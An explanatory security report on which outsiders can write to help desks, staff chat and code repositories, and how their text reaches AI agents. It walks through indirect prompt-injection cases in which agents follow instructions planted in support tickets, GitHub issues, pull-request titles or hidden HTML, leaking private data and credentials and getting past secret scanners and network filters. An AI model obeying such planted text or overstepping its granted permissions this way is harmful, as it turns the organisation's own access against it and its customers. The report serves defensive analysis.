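# Untrusted-input surfaces in business tools: who can write to support queues, pull requests, shared channels and bug trackers

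## What is an untrusted-input surface, and what changes when an agent reads it?

An untrusted-input surface is any place in a business's shared tools where someone the organisation does not vouch for can put text that an AI agent may later read. These tools include help desks, code repositories, bug trackers and staff chat systems. Many of them would be of little use if they did not accept text from outsiders, meaning people and programs with no employment or membership in the organisation. A customer writes to the help desk, a stranger reports a bug, a supplier joins a chat channel, and the other party's words on a sales call end up in a transcript.

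Untrusted-input surfaces existed long before AI agents. A hostile message in a support queue could always deceive the employee who opened it, or carry an attachment that exploited a software flaw. When an agent reads the message, ordinary text alone can cause it to operate the company's tools, without an attachment or a software flaw.

### Agents, connectors and triggers

An agent is a language model that reads data and acts through tools, for instance by sending a message, editing a record or running a command. Simon Willison (2025), in *111 posts tagged “ai-agents”*, describes agents as language models calling tools in a loop to achieve a goal. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) explains in its taxonomy of attacks on AI that an agent's software acts on the model's output, then feeds the result back to the model as further input. This loop is important for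 security because text that an agent fetches at one step can shape what it does at the next.

Agents reach other tools through connectors, software that lets them read from or act in a help desk, a repository or a mailbox. Many connectors use a common standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). On the code-hosting site GitHub, for example, a connector lets an assistant fetch bug reports and comments on demand (Nakibly and Babo, 2026, *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*).

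A trigger is the event that makes an agent read a text. Sometimes an employee triggers the agent by asking for a summary of a ticket or running a search. Nakibly and Babo point out that many agents on GitHub start work on events that any account can set off, such as opening an issue (GitHub's name for a bug report or request). An outsider can then choose when the agent reads their text, and no employee needs to be present. If an employee has to trigger the agent, the outsider must wait, but the agent may then be working with that employee's access, which can be much broader than an automated sorter's.

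### How text comes to act as a command

*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker places instructions in material that a model will read during its work, and the model follows them. Early work on manipulating language models had assumed that the attacker was the user, typing into the chat window. In an indirect attack, the attacker never uses the application. The text can sit in a web page or a file until the application retrieves it, or the attacker can send it directly, for instance in an email that an assistant processes. Greshake and colleagues demonstrated the attack against Bing's chat service, which then ran on GPT-4, against code-completion engines and against applications they had built for the purpose. They compared processing untrusted text to running a stranger's program, since the text could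 control whether and how the application called other software.

According to NIST, the attacker here is a third party who needs control over some resource that the model will take in, and the person harmed is often the model's own user. In a jailbreak, by contrast, the user tries to get around the model's restrictions. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025), who coined the term "prompt injection", complains that developers often confuse it with jailbreaking and then dismiss it because they see an embarrassing chatbot answer as the model vendor's problem. But when a company connects an agent to its help desk, prompt injection is plainly the company's own problem.

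A language model receives its operator's rules, the employee's request and the retrieved ticket as one sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (2026) argues that models follow instructions from the wrong source because every token passes through the same attention mechanism, the computation that relates tokens to one another, and nothing built into it separates a command from a passage that is only there for reading. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, makes the same argument for security professionals in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. He writes that a model has no underlying category of "data" or "instruction" and only predicts the next token from the text so far.

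Older software had a similar flaw, SQL injection, which has mostly been eliminated. In SQL injection, text that a visitor types into a web form runs as a command on the site's database. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, which pass the command and the visitor's text separately so that the database engine can never interpret the text as a command. Operating systems enforce a comparable rule in memory. As *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes it, code goes where programs can execute but not write, and data goes where they can write but not execute. A model's context window, the text it works from, has no equivalent separation. David C concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix like the one for SQL injection.

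Developers wrap each part of a model's input in tags that mark it as coming from the system's operator, the user or a tool, and they train models to give the tags different weight. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) calls such labels useful engineering practice but not a hard security boundary. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024) measured how well nine models of its day separated the two and found that none had a dedicated mechanism for doing so. Putting instructions in the operator's slot and data in the user's slot was not enough to separate them either.

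Those nine models are old, but later work suggests why better training has not solved the problem. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) built probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal state and estimate which role it assigns to a piece of text. They trained the probes on identical passages that differed only in their tags. When text sounded like one role but was tagged as another, the probes mostly indicated the role it sounded like. Over 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2 percent where the probes registered the least confusion to 70 percent where they registered the most. Probing requires access to a model's internals, so this evidence applies most directly to models with open weights. Extending it to the closed flagship models is a reasonable inference, since they use the same kind of tags.

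No labelling scheme is enough by itself, because much of the text on these surfaces is supposed to contain requests. Customers file tickets to ask for refunds, and users file bug reports to ask for repairs. An agent that ignored every request in its data would be safe but close to useless. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* says that a more nuanced policy would have to find the new instructions in the data and then decide which ones the agent should follow. It treats this separation as an open research problem and adds the words "if attainable".

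### Who writes the text, and whose agent reads it

It is hard to tell from a text's wording alone whether it is an attack. Nakibly and Babo give the example of a project that tells its own sorting agent to skip an issue, which is configuration. An outsider who tells the same agent to skip a security check is attacking it. Telling these cases apart requires knowing who wrote the text and whose agent reads it, whether the text is in a help desk, a chat channel or a code repository.

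On GitHub, the answers differ between READMEs and issues. A README is the file that introduces a software project. The project's maintainers write it, and visitors' agents read it, such as a coding assistant asked to integrate the software. An attack in a README would harm the visitor, and a maintainer would have to be willing to attack the project's own users. Anyone with a GitHub account can write an issue, even with no role in the project. The agents that read issues belong to the maintainers: sorting bots, AI code reviewers, and agents that run commands or write code. The likely victim of an attack in an issue is therefore the project.

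So "GitHub content" is too broad a category for judging risk, and "help desk content" may be too. A help article published by the company and a ticket written by a customer can sit in the same product and pass through the same connector.

### The confused deputy

Nakibly and Babo treat the issue queue as a case of the confused deputy, an old problem in computer security in which a program with authority ends up using it for someone who has none. The name comes from programmer Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, a 1988 account of an incident at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Users could give Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates source code, the name of a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics, so the operators had given it permission to write in its own directory, which also held the billing records. When a user supplied the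 name of the billing file, the operating system let the compiler write to it because the compiler had permission, and the billing information was lost.

Hardy rejects the obvious fixes. The compiler could refuse to write in other directories, but users had good reasons to send output there. It could check for the billing file's name, but that was not the only sensitive file. Hardy argues that the compiler had authority from two sources, its operators and whoever ran it, and no way to specify which one it was using for a given action. He proposes capabilities, references that both identify a file and carry permission to write to it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file but, having none for the billing file, could not trick the compiler into writing there.

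An agent reading a stranger's ticket is in the compiler's position, except that the stranger can write whole paragraphs rather than a file name. David C accepts the comparison but thinks the classical remedy does not work for language models. He calls them inherently confusable and advises designers to limit what a confused model can do. A position between his and Hardy's is possible. Nobody can attach a capability to a sentence inside the model, but the ordinary software that carries out the model's tool calls can still check whose authority is behind an action. David C himself recommends safeguards of this type, which do not depend on a language model.

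### Private data, untrusted text and an outbound channel

For data theft, Willison offers a simpler test, which he calls the lethal trifecta. An agent is vulnerable when it has access to private data, reads text that an attacker can control, and has an outbound channel, meaning any way to send information where an outsider can read it. Email, web requests and links that the user clicks all count as outbound channels. If any one of the three conditions is missing, the theft fails.

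A user can easily assemble the combination by accident when adding one connector for the mailbox and another for the web without considering what the two make possible together. A single connector can also hold all three parts. Willison (2025), in *Cato CTRL™ Threat Research*, describes how the security vendor Cato demonstrated this with the MCP connector of Atlassian, which makes help-desk and bug-tracking software. An outsider filed a support ticket, an employee used a connected AI tool on it, and the instructions in the ticket ran with the employee's privileges. The stolen data came back as a reply on the outsider's own ticket, so replies to customers on a support queue are themselves an outbound channel. The demonstration was a vendor's proof of concept and doesn't show that criminals had done the same.

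Willison (2025) concedes in *New prompt injection papers* that the test covers only data theft. An agent that deletes records or pays out money on a stranger's instructions does harm without leaking any secrets. He therefore welcomed a rule from Meta that covers changing a system's state as well as communicating externally.

### A ladder of writers

"Outsider" covers people about whom an organisation knows very different amounts. It helps to rank the writers by how much stands behind the name on a text:

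1. An anonymous sender, who needs only an email address or a public web form. The organisation may have nothing but the address, and that can be false.
2. A self-registered account, such as a GitHub login. It has a name and perhaps a history, but nobody in the organisation has checked who is behind it.
3. A known customer or partner, whom the organisation can connect to an order or a contract. It can hold this person to account later, though it has no control over who gets into their mailbox.
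4. A low-trust insider, meaning someone with an account in the organisation's tools but few rights, such as a guest, a contractor or a new member.
5. Software that relays an outsider's words: a form that opens tickets, a bot that copies chat messages into a tracker, a service that transcribes calls.

Relaying software is listed at the top, though it does not really belong there, to show that an account can have the organisation's full trust while the text it posts comes from an anonymous sender. Nakibly and Babo found a small case of this on GitHub. The owner of a game bot on the chat service Discord had a coding agent build the features that players asked for, and the bot filed those requests as issues on the players' behalf. One player's request included a backdoor that favoured the player. Anyone who checked only which account had filed the issue would have seen the project's own bot.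 Such a relay loses the text's origin, meaning the record of who first wrote it and through which channel it arrived.

### An invented support agent

Suppose an online furniture shop runs a support agent that can read orders, issue refunds and send email, a deliberately simple set of permissions. The agent starts work whenever a ticket arrives. A stranger submits one through the public contact form.

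| Action | What the stranger may do | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| Write in the support queue | Yes | Yes |
| Read orders | None | Every customer's |
| Refund money | Ask for it | Issue it |
| Send email | From a private address | From the shop's address, to anyone |

The two columns differ in what the stranger stands to gain: other customers' orders, the shop's money and the shop's name on an email. If the agent takes a passage in the ticket as an instruction, it can look up somebody else's order and email the details out, so this one agent has every element of Willison's combination. It can also refund a purchase the stranger never made, which doesn't require any private data to leave the shop, or write to real customers from an address they have reason to trust.

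David C measures the possible damage by the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. He also cites a rule of thumb from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. If the shop applied this rule strictly, the agent would have only the stranger's privileges while it handled the ticket, and it could no longer issue refunds, which is what the shop bought it to do. A workable design has to give the agent something between full access and the stranger's privileges, perhaps by letting it propose a refund that a fixed rule or an employee then approves.

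The shop can't easily predict whether a given ticket would succeed, because the same model can respond differently to the same text on different days. The two columns are much easier to establish because they follow from permissions the shop granted, and it can compare them before the first ticket arrives.

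## Who can write to a customer support queue?

The stranger in the furniture-shop example wrote through a contact form, but a help desk usually accepts messages in several other ways. People can email the support address, sign in to a customer portal, use the chat window on the company's website, attach files, copy in a colleague, or reply to an existing ticket. The checks on the writer differ by route, so an administrator can restrict the web form and still leave the email address open.

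Zendesk, a help-desk product whose customers include Discord and The Washington Post, is a good main example because it has settings for all of these routes. Its documentation calls human support workers "agents", but this report calls them "staff" and uses "agent" only for AI agents.

### Open, restricted and closed help desks

A Zendesk administrator decides who may submit support requests, and Zendesk describes three arrangements. An open help desk accepts requests from anyone and creates a user account for each new writer. A restricted one accepts them only from email domains the company has approved. A closed one accepts them only from people the company has added, as an internal IT desk typically would. Even with a closed desk, an unknown person can send in a request, which staff can then approve and add to the queue.

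An open desk can still require people to register with a name and an email address. If it does, Zendesk suspends requests sent through the web form, the chat widget or email until the sender confirms their address. By default, the help centre shows a sign-up page but registration is optional.

Registration turns an anonymous sender into a self-registered account. It shows that somebody had access to a particular mailbox, and anyone can get a mailbox in minutes. Zendesk recommends registration as a way to keep out spam but says some will still get through. It also warns that on an open help desk, any visitor can register while submitting a request and then read help articles restricted to signed-in users.

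Other products offer much the same choice. Jira Service Management, Atlassian's help desk, has a setting labelled "Open - Anyone can submit requests to this project", according to Atlassian's *Users added in CC are not getting added as request participants*. An early self-hosted version let administrators choose between open sign-up and a fixed list of customers, as Atlassian's *Managing access to your service desk* explains. Zoho Desk can open its help centre to anyone or only to registered users, and Zoho's *Help Center Permissions* warns that the open option may bring in spam and irrelevant tickets. Freshdesk administrators can limit the portal's ticket form to people who have logged in, according to *How can we allow only logged-in users to create tickets*, a help page from Wedosoft, a company that uses Freshdesk.

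Well-informed companies choose the open setting too. GitLab, which makes software for hosting and building code, publishes its Zendesk configuration. GitLab's *End users* lists "Anybody can submit tickets" as enabled, so a stranger who writes to the queue is using it as intended.

### What each way in checks

Until early 2026, a person who had not signed in could type any email address into an open Zendesk form and create a live ticket at once. Between March and May of that year, Zendesk switched on a check that suspends each such request and emails a link to the address on the form (Zendesk, 2026). The request becomes a live ticket when someone clicks the link or a staff member recovers it. Zendesk repeats the check for every anonymous request, even when the address belongs to a customer who has already confirmed it. Administrators can turn the check off, though Zendesk says it may turn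 it back on for an account that spammers are exploiting.

This affects agents as well as spam. Zendesk's automatic rules, called triggers, don't run on suspended tickets, so an agent that a trigger starts would not read the text until someone released the ticket. The change also ended the automatic AI replies, based on help articles, that anonymous visitors used to see after filling in the form. But a stranger with a working mailbox can pass the check with one click, and everything they typed or attached then enters the queue unchanged.

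The check covers the web form, the contact form in Zendesk's older chat widget, its software kit for apps, and the programming interface that other software uses to submit requests. It doesn't cover email, messaging, phone calls or requests that come without an email address. According to Zendesk's *Creating and managing requests*, an anonymous request through the programming interface requires only a name, "real or arbitrary".

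| Way into an open Zendesk | Check on the writer | What an administrator can change |
|---|---|---|
| Support email address | Spam filters, and a check of the sending domain at a level the company picks | The level of domain checking; whether writers must register |
| Web form, not signed in | A test for bots and a link sent to the address given | Turn the link off; require registration |
| Portal, signed in | A confirmed email address, a social media login or the company's own login system | The login method; which email domains to accept |
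| Contact form in the older chat widget | A link sent to the address given, but no CAPTCHA (a test for bots) | Turn the link off; require authentication, which stops anonymous tickets from the widget |
| Being copied into a ticket | None beyond the address that somebody added | Turn copying off; block particular addresses |

The chat widget is harder to secure than the web form. Zendesk always uses CAPTCHA on the web form but doesn't offer it in the widget. An administrator can require all software that submits requests to authenticate, but this setting is off by default, and turning it on would remove the widget's contact form for customers who haven't signed in. The email check doesn't cover Zendesk's newer messaging channels.

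Zendesk scans every attachment for malware and blocks the files it flags, although administrators and authorised staff can override the block. The scan does little against indirect prompt injection, because malware scanners look for files that could harm a computer. They would have no grounds to flag an otherwise ordinary PDF that contains a paragraph addressed to an AI assistant.

People who never opened a ticket can write to one if they are copied into it. If the company allows it, Zendesk lets staff and signed-in customers copy other people into a ticket, and those people can then add to it by replying to the notification emails. A blocklist can stop particular addresses from being copied in, but their owners can still open their own tickets.

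A customer may also forward a notification to someone unconnected with the ticket. If that person replies, their text becomes an internal note with a warning to staff, according to Zendesk's *Understanding when email replies become public or private comments*. Zendesk calls this rare. Hiding the text from the customer is a sensible precaution when people handle the ticket, but it could mislead an AI agent. Staff use internal notes to write to one another, so a designer might well tell an agent to trust them more than the customer's messages. The agent would then give extra weight to the person the company knows least about. The warning is an icon in the staff interface, so an agent that gets only the text through a connector may never receive it. It would be safer to base trust on who wrote each comment than on whether the comment is public or private.

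### What email authentication proves about a sender

Anyone can put any name and address on the From line of an email. Three standards help the receiving system detect forgeries, and Zendesk can apply all of them to incoming mail.

Sender Policy Framework (SPF) lets the receiver check whether a message came from a server that the domain's owner has listed as allowed to send its mail. With DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM), the sending domain attaches a cryptographic signature, which the receiver verifies with a published key. A message can pass either test for a domain other than the one its reader sees. Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC) addresses this problem. According to Suped's vendor guide *How to set up DMARC/DKIM/SPF for Zendesk* (2026), it requires a message to pass at least one of the two tests for a domain that matches the visible From address.

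A pass therefore shows that the message came through a system authorised by the domain in the From line, but not who wrote it. A stranger writing from their own webmail account will pass, and so will a thief who has a customer's password. Someone who registers a domain that looks like a supplier's can set up all three standards on it correctly. The result also does not show whether the text is safe for an agent to read. It is useful for narrower questions, such as whether to discuss an order with someone who claims to be the customer at a given address.

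Zendesk lets companies choose how strictly to check customers' mail. The lowest level suspends only blatant forgeries. The middle level applies DMARC to mail sent directly to a Zendesk address. The highest level also covers mail that the company forwards to Zendesk from its own address. It uses a fourth standard, Authenticated Received Chain (ARC), which preserves the original test results when a message passes through a forwarding server. Zendesk urges companies to turn the checks on, starting with the middle level, because strict checks on forwarded mail can also suspend legitimate messages.

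The middle level may leave out a good deal of mail. daniel, a teenage security researcher who has studied many companies' Zendesk set-ups, most often saw companies forward everything from their own support address to Zendesk. A company that does this at the middle level gets no DMARC check on mail sent to its main public address. Zendesk always runs the authentication checks on messages that claim to come from staff, and administrators can't turn them off.

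### From the help desk into staff chat

Help desks were a security risk well before anyone connected an agent to them. In 2017 the Belgian security researcher Inti De Ceukelaire used support queues to get into companies' internal chat, a method he called Ticket Trick. Chat services such as Slack and Yammer could admit anyone with an email address at the company's domain, on the assumption that only employees had one. Help desks and issue trackers undermined that assumption, as The Next Web's *This hacker gained access to hundreds of companies through their helpdesk* (2017) describes. GitLab, for example, gave users gitlab.com addresses for filing issues by email. De Ceukelaire was able to join GitLab's Slack workspace with his project's address because Slack's confirmation message arrived there as an issue he could read.

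A second version worked against companies with a single support address. Some help desks let people read tickets filed from an email address without proving that they owned it. De Ceukelaire used this to read a confirmation that Slack had sent to Vimeo's support queue, and Vimeo paid him $2,000 for reporting it. SecurityWeek's *Internal Communications of Many Firms Exposed by Helpdesk Flaws* attributes the problem to portals that accepted any address without checking it. The Next Web instead reported that the products De Ceukelaire tested did verify addresses, but that some companies had added their own login systems, which skipped this step. He also found ways around verification in two products, Zendesk and Kayako.

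Slack added a random token to the address it sent confirmations from, which blocked the second version. The first still worked, so GitLab made its workspace invitation-only. Microsoft, which owns Yammer, told The Next Web that the technique was not a vulnerability because the attacker would first have to compromise an account. That doesn't fit the GitLab case, where De Ceukelaire used an address that GitLab had given him. He demonstrated Ticket Trick on real companies and found no sign that anyone had used it before him, so it isn't known to have been part of a criminal campaign.

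In 2024 daniel, then 15, found another way into support queues. By his own account, Zendesk would accept a forged reply to an existing ticket as coming from the customer who had opened it. If the forged email also copied in the attacker, Zendesk gave the attacker access to the ticket's whole history. He combined this with confirmation codes that Apple sent to companies' support addresses, and so got into their Slack workspaces.

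HackerOne, which screened bug reports for Zendesk, rejected his report because the programme did not cover forged email, and Zendesk at first declined to reconsider. He then warned affected companies directly, and Zendesk reopened the matter. It confirmed a fix on 2 July 2024, two months after his report. Individual companies paid him more than $50,000 in total, but Zendesk paid him nothing, saying he had broken the disclosure rules by telling its customers.

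Zendesk's explanation shows how much it had relied on spam filtering to catch forgeries. One of its two filters gave the forged messages a low score and the other gave them a very high one, but Zendesk had not been using the second filter's score in this case. Its fix was to use that score whenever an email was about to join an existing ticket, and to suspend certain account emails from Apple and Google. These measures screen for messages that look suspicious, whereas sender authentication checks whether the named domain authorised the message. Zendesk said it would look into strengthening sender authentication over the following months.

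In both cases the outsider wrote to the queue only as a way to read it. This also matters for agents, because anyone who can see a ticket's history can see whatever an agent later writes there. The rules on who may join a ticket therefore help determine whether an agent's replies are an outbound channel.

### Open forms as spam relays

In October 2025, strangers began using open ticket forms for real attacks, and on a larger scale. The security journalist Brian Krebs received thousands of emails within a few hours from the help desks of hundreds of companies (KrebsOnSecurity, 2025). Someone had submitted requests in his name, and each company's Zendesk had automatically sent him a confirmation. The sender could choose the subject line of each confirmation, and some contained personal insults or warnings of a supposed police investigation.

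Zendesk limited how many requests anyone could create at once, but the attackers spread theirs over many companies. Its advisory called the attack a possible side effect of letting unverified people submit requests, not a vulnerability. It advised companies to remove the submitter's text from automatic confirmations or to accept tickets only from users they had added. Krebs blamed the companies too, because confirming each address before replying to it would have prevented the attack.

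Another wave began on 18 January 2026. According to TechRadar's *Zendesk tickets hijacked in massive spam campaign*, the emails contained neither malware nor phishing links. Malwarebytes' *Spammers abuse Zendesk to flood inboxes with legitimate-looking emails, but why?* (2026) speculates that the motive may have been a test of the system or a grudge against Zendesk. Zendesk said it had added monitoring and limits, but CERT.at's *Tageszusammenfassung* (2026), a daily bulletin from Austria's computer emergency team, recorded that the spam was back by early February. On 26 February Zendesk announced the email check for anonymous requests. Some of its customers objected at once. In *Verification for anonymous help center requests*, Tommy12 (2026) said he did not want to burden his company's customers with an extra email.

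The floods also show the limits of email authentication. TechRadar's *A fresh wave of Zendesk spam emails is hitting users* explains that the messages passed most spam filters because they came from a legitimate Zendesk system. An email that appeared to come from The Washington Post's help desk did come from there, but it contained a stranger's words.

Nobody seems to have aimed these floods at AI agents, but they put a false name on every ticket, which an agent could act on. If someone had typed a real customer's email address into the furniture shop's form, an agent that looked up orders by that address would have opened the customer's records. The agent could then have cancelled the customer's order, even though an ordinary reply would go to the customer and, according to Zendesk's advisory, the spammer has no access to the ticket. The 2026 email check makes this much harder through the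 web form, as long as the company keeps it on and staff don't release unconfirmed requests by hand.

### An employee's agent reads the ticket

In the June 2025 Cato demonstration that Willison used to illustrate his lethal trifecta, the ticket's text was aimed at an agent. The target was the MCP connector for Jira Service Management, which Atlassian had launched the month before, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Warn of 'Living off AI' Attacks*.

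In *PoC Attack Targeting Atlassian's Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, Waizel, Attiya and Bamberger (2025) describe an attack in which an outsider submitted a ticket through the service portal. With an ordinary web search, they also found many companies' portals that an attacker could try. They didn't attack those portals, so the search shows only how easily an outsider can find one.

A support engineer triggered the attack by using Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, through the connector, to process the ticket. An attacker would probably not wait long for this, since support engineers process tickets all day. The agent used the engineer's permissions to copy internal data into the ticket, and the outsider never connected to Atlassian's MCP server.

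Waizel and colleagues report a working demonstration but give no success rate or number of attempts. The demonstration shows that the route existed in mid-2025, but not how often the same ticket would work against a current model. Waizel and colleagues also sell a product that controls the use of AI tools, so they have some interest in making the danger look general. Still, they seem right that this is a pattern and not a fault specific to Atlassian, since connectors to other help desks can complete the trifecta too.

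On the day Cato published, Willison wrote that he could not tell whether Atlassian had made any fix, and he doubted that it could do much while one connector held all three parts.

Waizel and colleagues describe a second attack, which they did not demonstrate. A criminal takes over the email account of a partner who is allowed to submit enhancement requests, and sends one containing instructions with a hidden purpose. When a product manager later answers it with an AI-generated reply, the agent follows the instructions and adds a comment to every open Jira issue, linking to a fake internal page. A tester clicks the link the next day, and malware reaches the tester's machine.

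This chain has more steps that could fail, since the agent has to carry out a long task unnoticed and an employee has to click the link. But it shows two weaknesses that the demonstration doesn't. First, email authentication would not help, because the request really does come from the partner's mailbox. Second, the agent spreads the harmful text from the support queue to other issues, as staff might do by hand when they copy a ticket into an engineering tracker. The tester then sees the link in an internal tool, where text from a stranger looks as if a colleague wrote it.

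The two attacks also call for different safeguards. Willison recommends requiring a person's confirmation before the connector posts any reply that an attacker could see. This would have interrupted the theft in the demonstration, but it would not cover the comments in the second attack, which are internal. Waizel and colleagues suggest blocking any use of the connector to create, add or edit something, or at least raising an alert. Blocking would stop both attacks, but it would also prevent the agent from creating issues and pages, which Atlassian had advertised as a reason to use the connector. The agent could then do little more than read and summarise.

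## Who can write to a public code repository?

A company that develops software in the open keeps its code in a public repository on a site such as GitHub or GitLab. Anyone can read the repository, and anyone with a free account can usually file issues and propose changes. Most of these writers have self-registered accounts, the second rung on the ladder of writers. They can't change the project's code without a maintainer's approval, but they can write in many text fields around it, and a maintainer's agent may read any of them.

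### The fields an outsider can fill

Outsiders propose a change by copying the repository to create a fork, editing the fork, and opening a pull request that asks the maintainers to merge the edits. GitLab calls a pull request a "merge request."

| Field | What the outsider controls | What an agent may do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Issue title and body | All the text | Sort the issue, answer it or write code to resolve it |
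| Comments on issues and pull requests | All the text | Start work, if the comment mentions the agent by name |
| Pull request title and description | All the text | Read them as an explanation of the code under review |
| Changed files | Any file in the fork, including documentation and settings for AI agents | Review the files, or load some of them as instructions |
| Reviews | Comments on particular lines, and an overall verdict | Treat the comments as requests for changes |
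| Branch names and commit messages | Both, plus the name and email address on each commit | Receive them along with the code |

The name on a commit can be faked, like the From line of an email. Git, the version-control program that both sites use, records whatever name and address the writer has configured, so an unsigned commit can carry a maintainer's name. The account that opened the pull request is better evidence of where the text came from.

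Even a short field such as a branch name can carry an attack. ClawdBytes (2026), a site that summarises security news, reports that the security company BeyondTrust used a crafted branch name to steal the login token that OpenAI's coding agent Codex used to copy repositories. OpenAI rated the flaw critical and had fixed it by 5 February 2026, before BeyondTrust demonstrated it publicly in March.

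Maintainers may also see less of a field than their agents do. People write issues, comments and descriptions in Markdown, a simple formatting language that can contain HTML. GitHub shows readers the formatted page, where some of the HTML isn't visible, but an agent may receive the source, including this hidden text.

GitLab has nearly the same fields. It also has a Service Desk feature that turns emails into issues, so a project that enables it accepts text from people without a GitLab account.

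### What GitHub's labels show about a writer

GitHub attaches a label called an author association to each issue, comment and pull request. It describes how the account relates to the repository:

- Owner, member or collaborator: the account owns the repository, belongs to the organisation that owns it, or has an invitation to work on it.
- Contributor: the repository already contains a commit from this account.
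- First-time contributor or first-timer: the account has no earlier commit in this repository, or none anywhere on GitHub.
- None: the account has no connection to the repository.

A workflow can read the label and refuse to start an agent for some writers. GitHub assigns the label, so outsiders can't choose their own, as they can with the name on a commit.

"Contributor" is the label most likely to mislead, because it suggests membership of the team when a person can get it by having one spelling correction accepted. If a project lets contributors start its agent, anyone who has ever had a small fix merged can do so. The owner, member and collaborator labels are stronger evidence, since somebody deliberately granted each of them. But a member may be a contractor with few rights, and the label stays the same if a thief is using the account.

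The labels also describe the account that posted the text, which may not belong to the person who wrote it. When a maintainer pastes a customer's complaint into an issue, the issue carries the maintainer's label. The Discord bot that filed players' requests under its own name would have caused the same confusion.

### Which events start an agent, and with what rights

Many repository agents run in GitHub Actions, GitHub's automation service. A maintainer writes a workflow, a file that names an event and the steps to run when it happens. GitHub runs those steps on a temporary machine called a runner. The workflow can use secrets, such as the API key for a paid AI model, and it receives a temporary token for accessing the repository.

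*GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) reports that a GitHub search in September 2026 found roughly 30,300 workflow files that referred to Anthropic's Claude Code Action. About 2,200 referred to OpenAI's equivalent and 1,600 to Google's. These counts show how widely developers have adopted the tools, but not how many of the workflows accept text from strangers.

| Event | Who can cause it | Rights of the workflow |
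|---|---|---|
| A new issue, or a comment on one | Any account | The project's own, including the secrets the workflow uses |
| A pull request from a fork, through the ordinary `pull_request` event | Any account | Reduced, with no repository secrets by default |
| A pull request from a fork, through the `pull_request_target` event | Any account | The project's own, including secrets |
| Assigning an issue | A maintainer, or automation that assigns issues | The project's own |

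GitHub withholds secrets from forks because a pull request can contain code, and a workflow that tests the code has to run it. Without the restriction, a stranger could submit code that prints the project's keys. Security guides have therefore long advised maintainers to use `pull_request` and avoid `pull_request_target`. But an AI reviewer that needs one of those secrets to call its model can't get it under `pull_request`. Isbarov and colleagues call `pull_request_target` the natural configuration for projects that want fully automated review of outside contributions. Google documents this configuration for its own agent, with a security warning.

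An agent can do harm without running a stranger's code, because the stranger's words may be enough to make it misuse commands it is already allowed to run. The old advice also misses this risk, because it assumes that the danger lies in running the code. Maintainers may see no reason to restrict workflows that read issues, since issues contain no code to run, but those workflows have the project's own permissions.

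Some agents check who wrote the input before they start. Claude Code Action has a setting for which users without write access may trigger it, and Isbarov and colleagues found that Anthropic's published example for sorting issues sets it to everyone. The example workflow for Cline, an open-source coding agent, starts on any comment that mentions the agent, without checking who wrote it. A maintainer who copies either example therefore lets strangers trigger the agent.

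GitHub can also require a maintainer to approve a workflow run from an outside contributor before any step begins. On GitLab, when a merge request comes from a fork, its pipelines (GitLab's version of workflows) normally run in the fork. They run in the main project, with that project's resources, only if one of its members chooses to run them there.

Such platform rules can stop an attack that looks certain to work. Isbarov and colleagues tested a workflow in which Claude repaired failed builds. Text they sent from the repository owner's account appeared in an error log and led Claude to move a release label to unreviewed code in all five runs. When they repeated the attack from an outsider's fork, the workflow never started, because it first checks a field that GitHub leaves empty in that case.

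### Attacks that wait for a maintainer

In May 2025 the security company Invariant Labs demonstrated an attack through GitHub's official MCP connector. An outsider filed an issue containing instructions for an AI assistant in a developer's public repository, and the developer later asked an assistant to look through the open issues. The assistant, which could also read the developer's private repositories, followed the instructions and put private information into a public pull request. The connector alone provided all three elements of Willison's trifecta. Invariant Labs recommended limiting an assistant to one repository per session.

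GitHub's Copilot coding agent also starts work only when a maintainer assigns it an issue, which it then tries to resolve with a pull request. This step gives little protection, as the security consultancy Trail of Bits showed in August 2025. Its *Prompt injection engineering for attackers* describes an issue in which an attacker asked for Spanish and French translations of a small web application and hid further instructions in HTML that GitHub didn't display. Copilot added the translations along with a tampered component that let the attacker run commands on the server.

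The attack required a maintainer to assign the issue and merge the resulting pull request. The issue looked like a helpful request. The tampering was in a lock file, a long machine-written list of the exact components a program uses, and Trail of Bits observes that programmers rarely review such files. The consultancy attacked its own demonstration repository and published the issue and the pull request, but gave no success rate.

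The security researcher Aonan Guan used the same agent to steal credentials. In *Comment and Control*, Guan (2026) tested agents from three vendors with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University. He calls the Copilot attack the most interesting because GitHub had added three safeguards to the model's own resistance. GitHub removed sensitive values from the environment where the agent ran commands, scanned the agent's changes for secrets before publishing them, and limited its network connections to approved sites.

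None of the three defenses stopped the attack. The agent could still read the credentials from other processes on the same machine. The scanner looked for GitHub tokens in their usual format, which the agent's output no longer matched. The network filter had to allow connections to GitHub, where the agent's pull request was. Four credentials ended up in a file that the outsider could download. A maintainer had assigned the issue after seeing only its harmless visible text.

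The two accounts differ on whether GitHub removes HTML comments, which browsers don't display, before passing an issue to Copilot. Trail of Bits found that it did, but Guan's hidden text was in an HTML comment and reached the agent. GitHub may have changed its processing between the two tests, or the text may have arrived by another path. Either way, a maintainer can't safely assume that GitHub still removes these comments.

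### Attacks that an outsider can start

The other two agents in Guan's research can start without a maintainer. One, Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, examines pull requests for security flaws. Its workflow inserted the pull request's title directly into the model's instructions. The agent could run any command and inherited every secret in its environment. A malicious title led it to collect the project's Anthropic key and GitHub token, which the workflow then posted as a supposed security finding.

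Google's Gemini CLI Action read an issue's title, body and comments, and posted its own Gemini key in a public comment. In both attacks, the outsider wrote the input and collected the result on GitHub, so they needed no server of their own.

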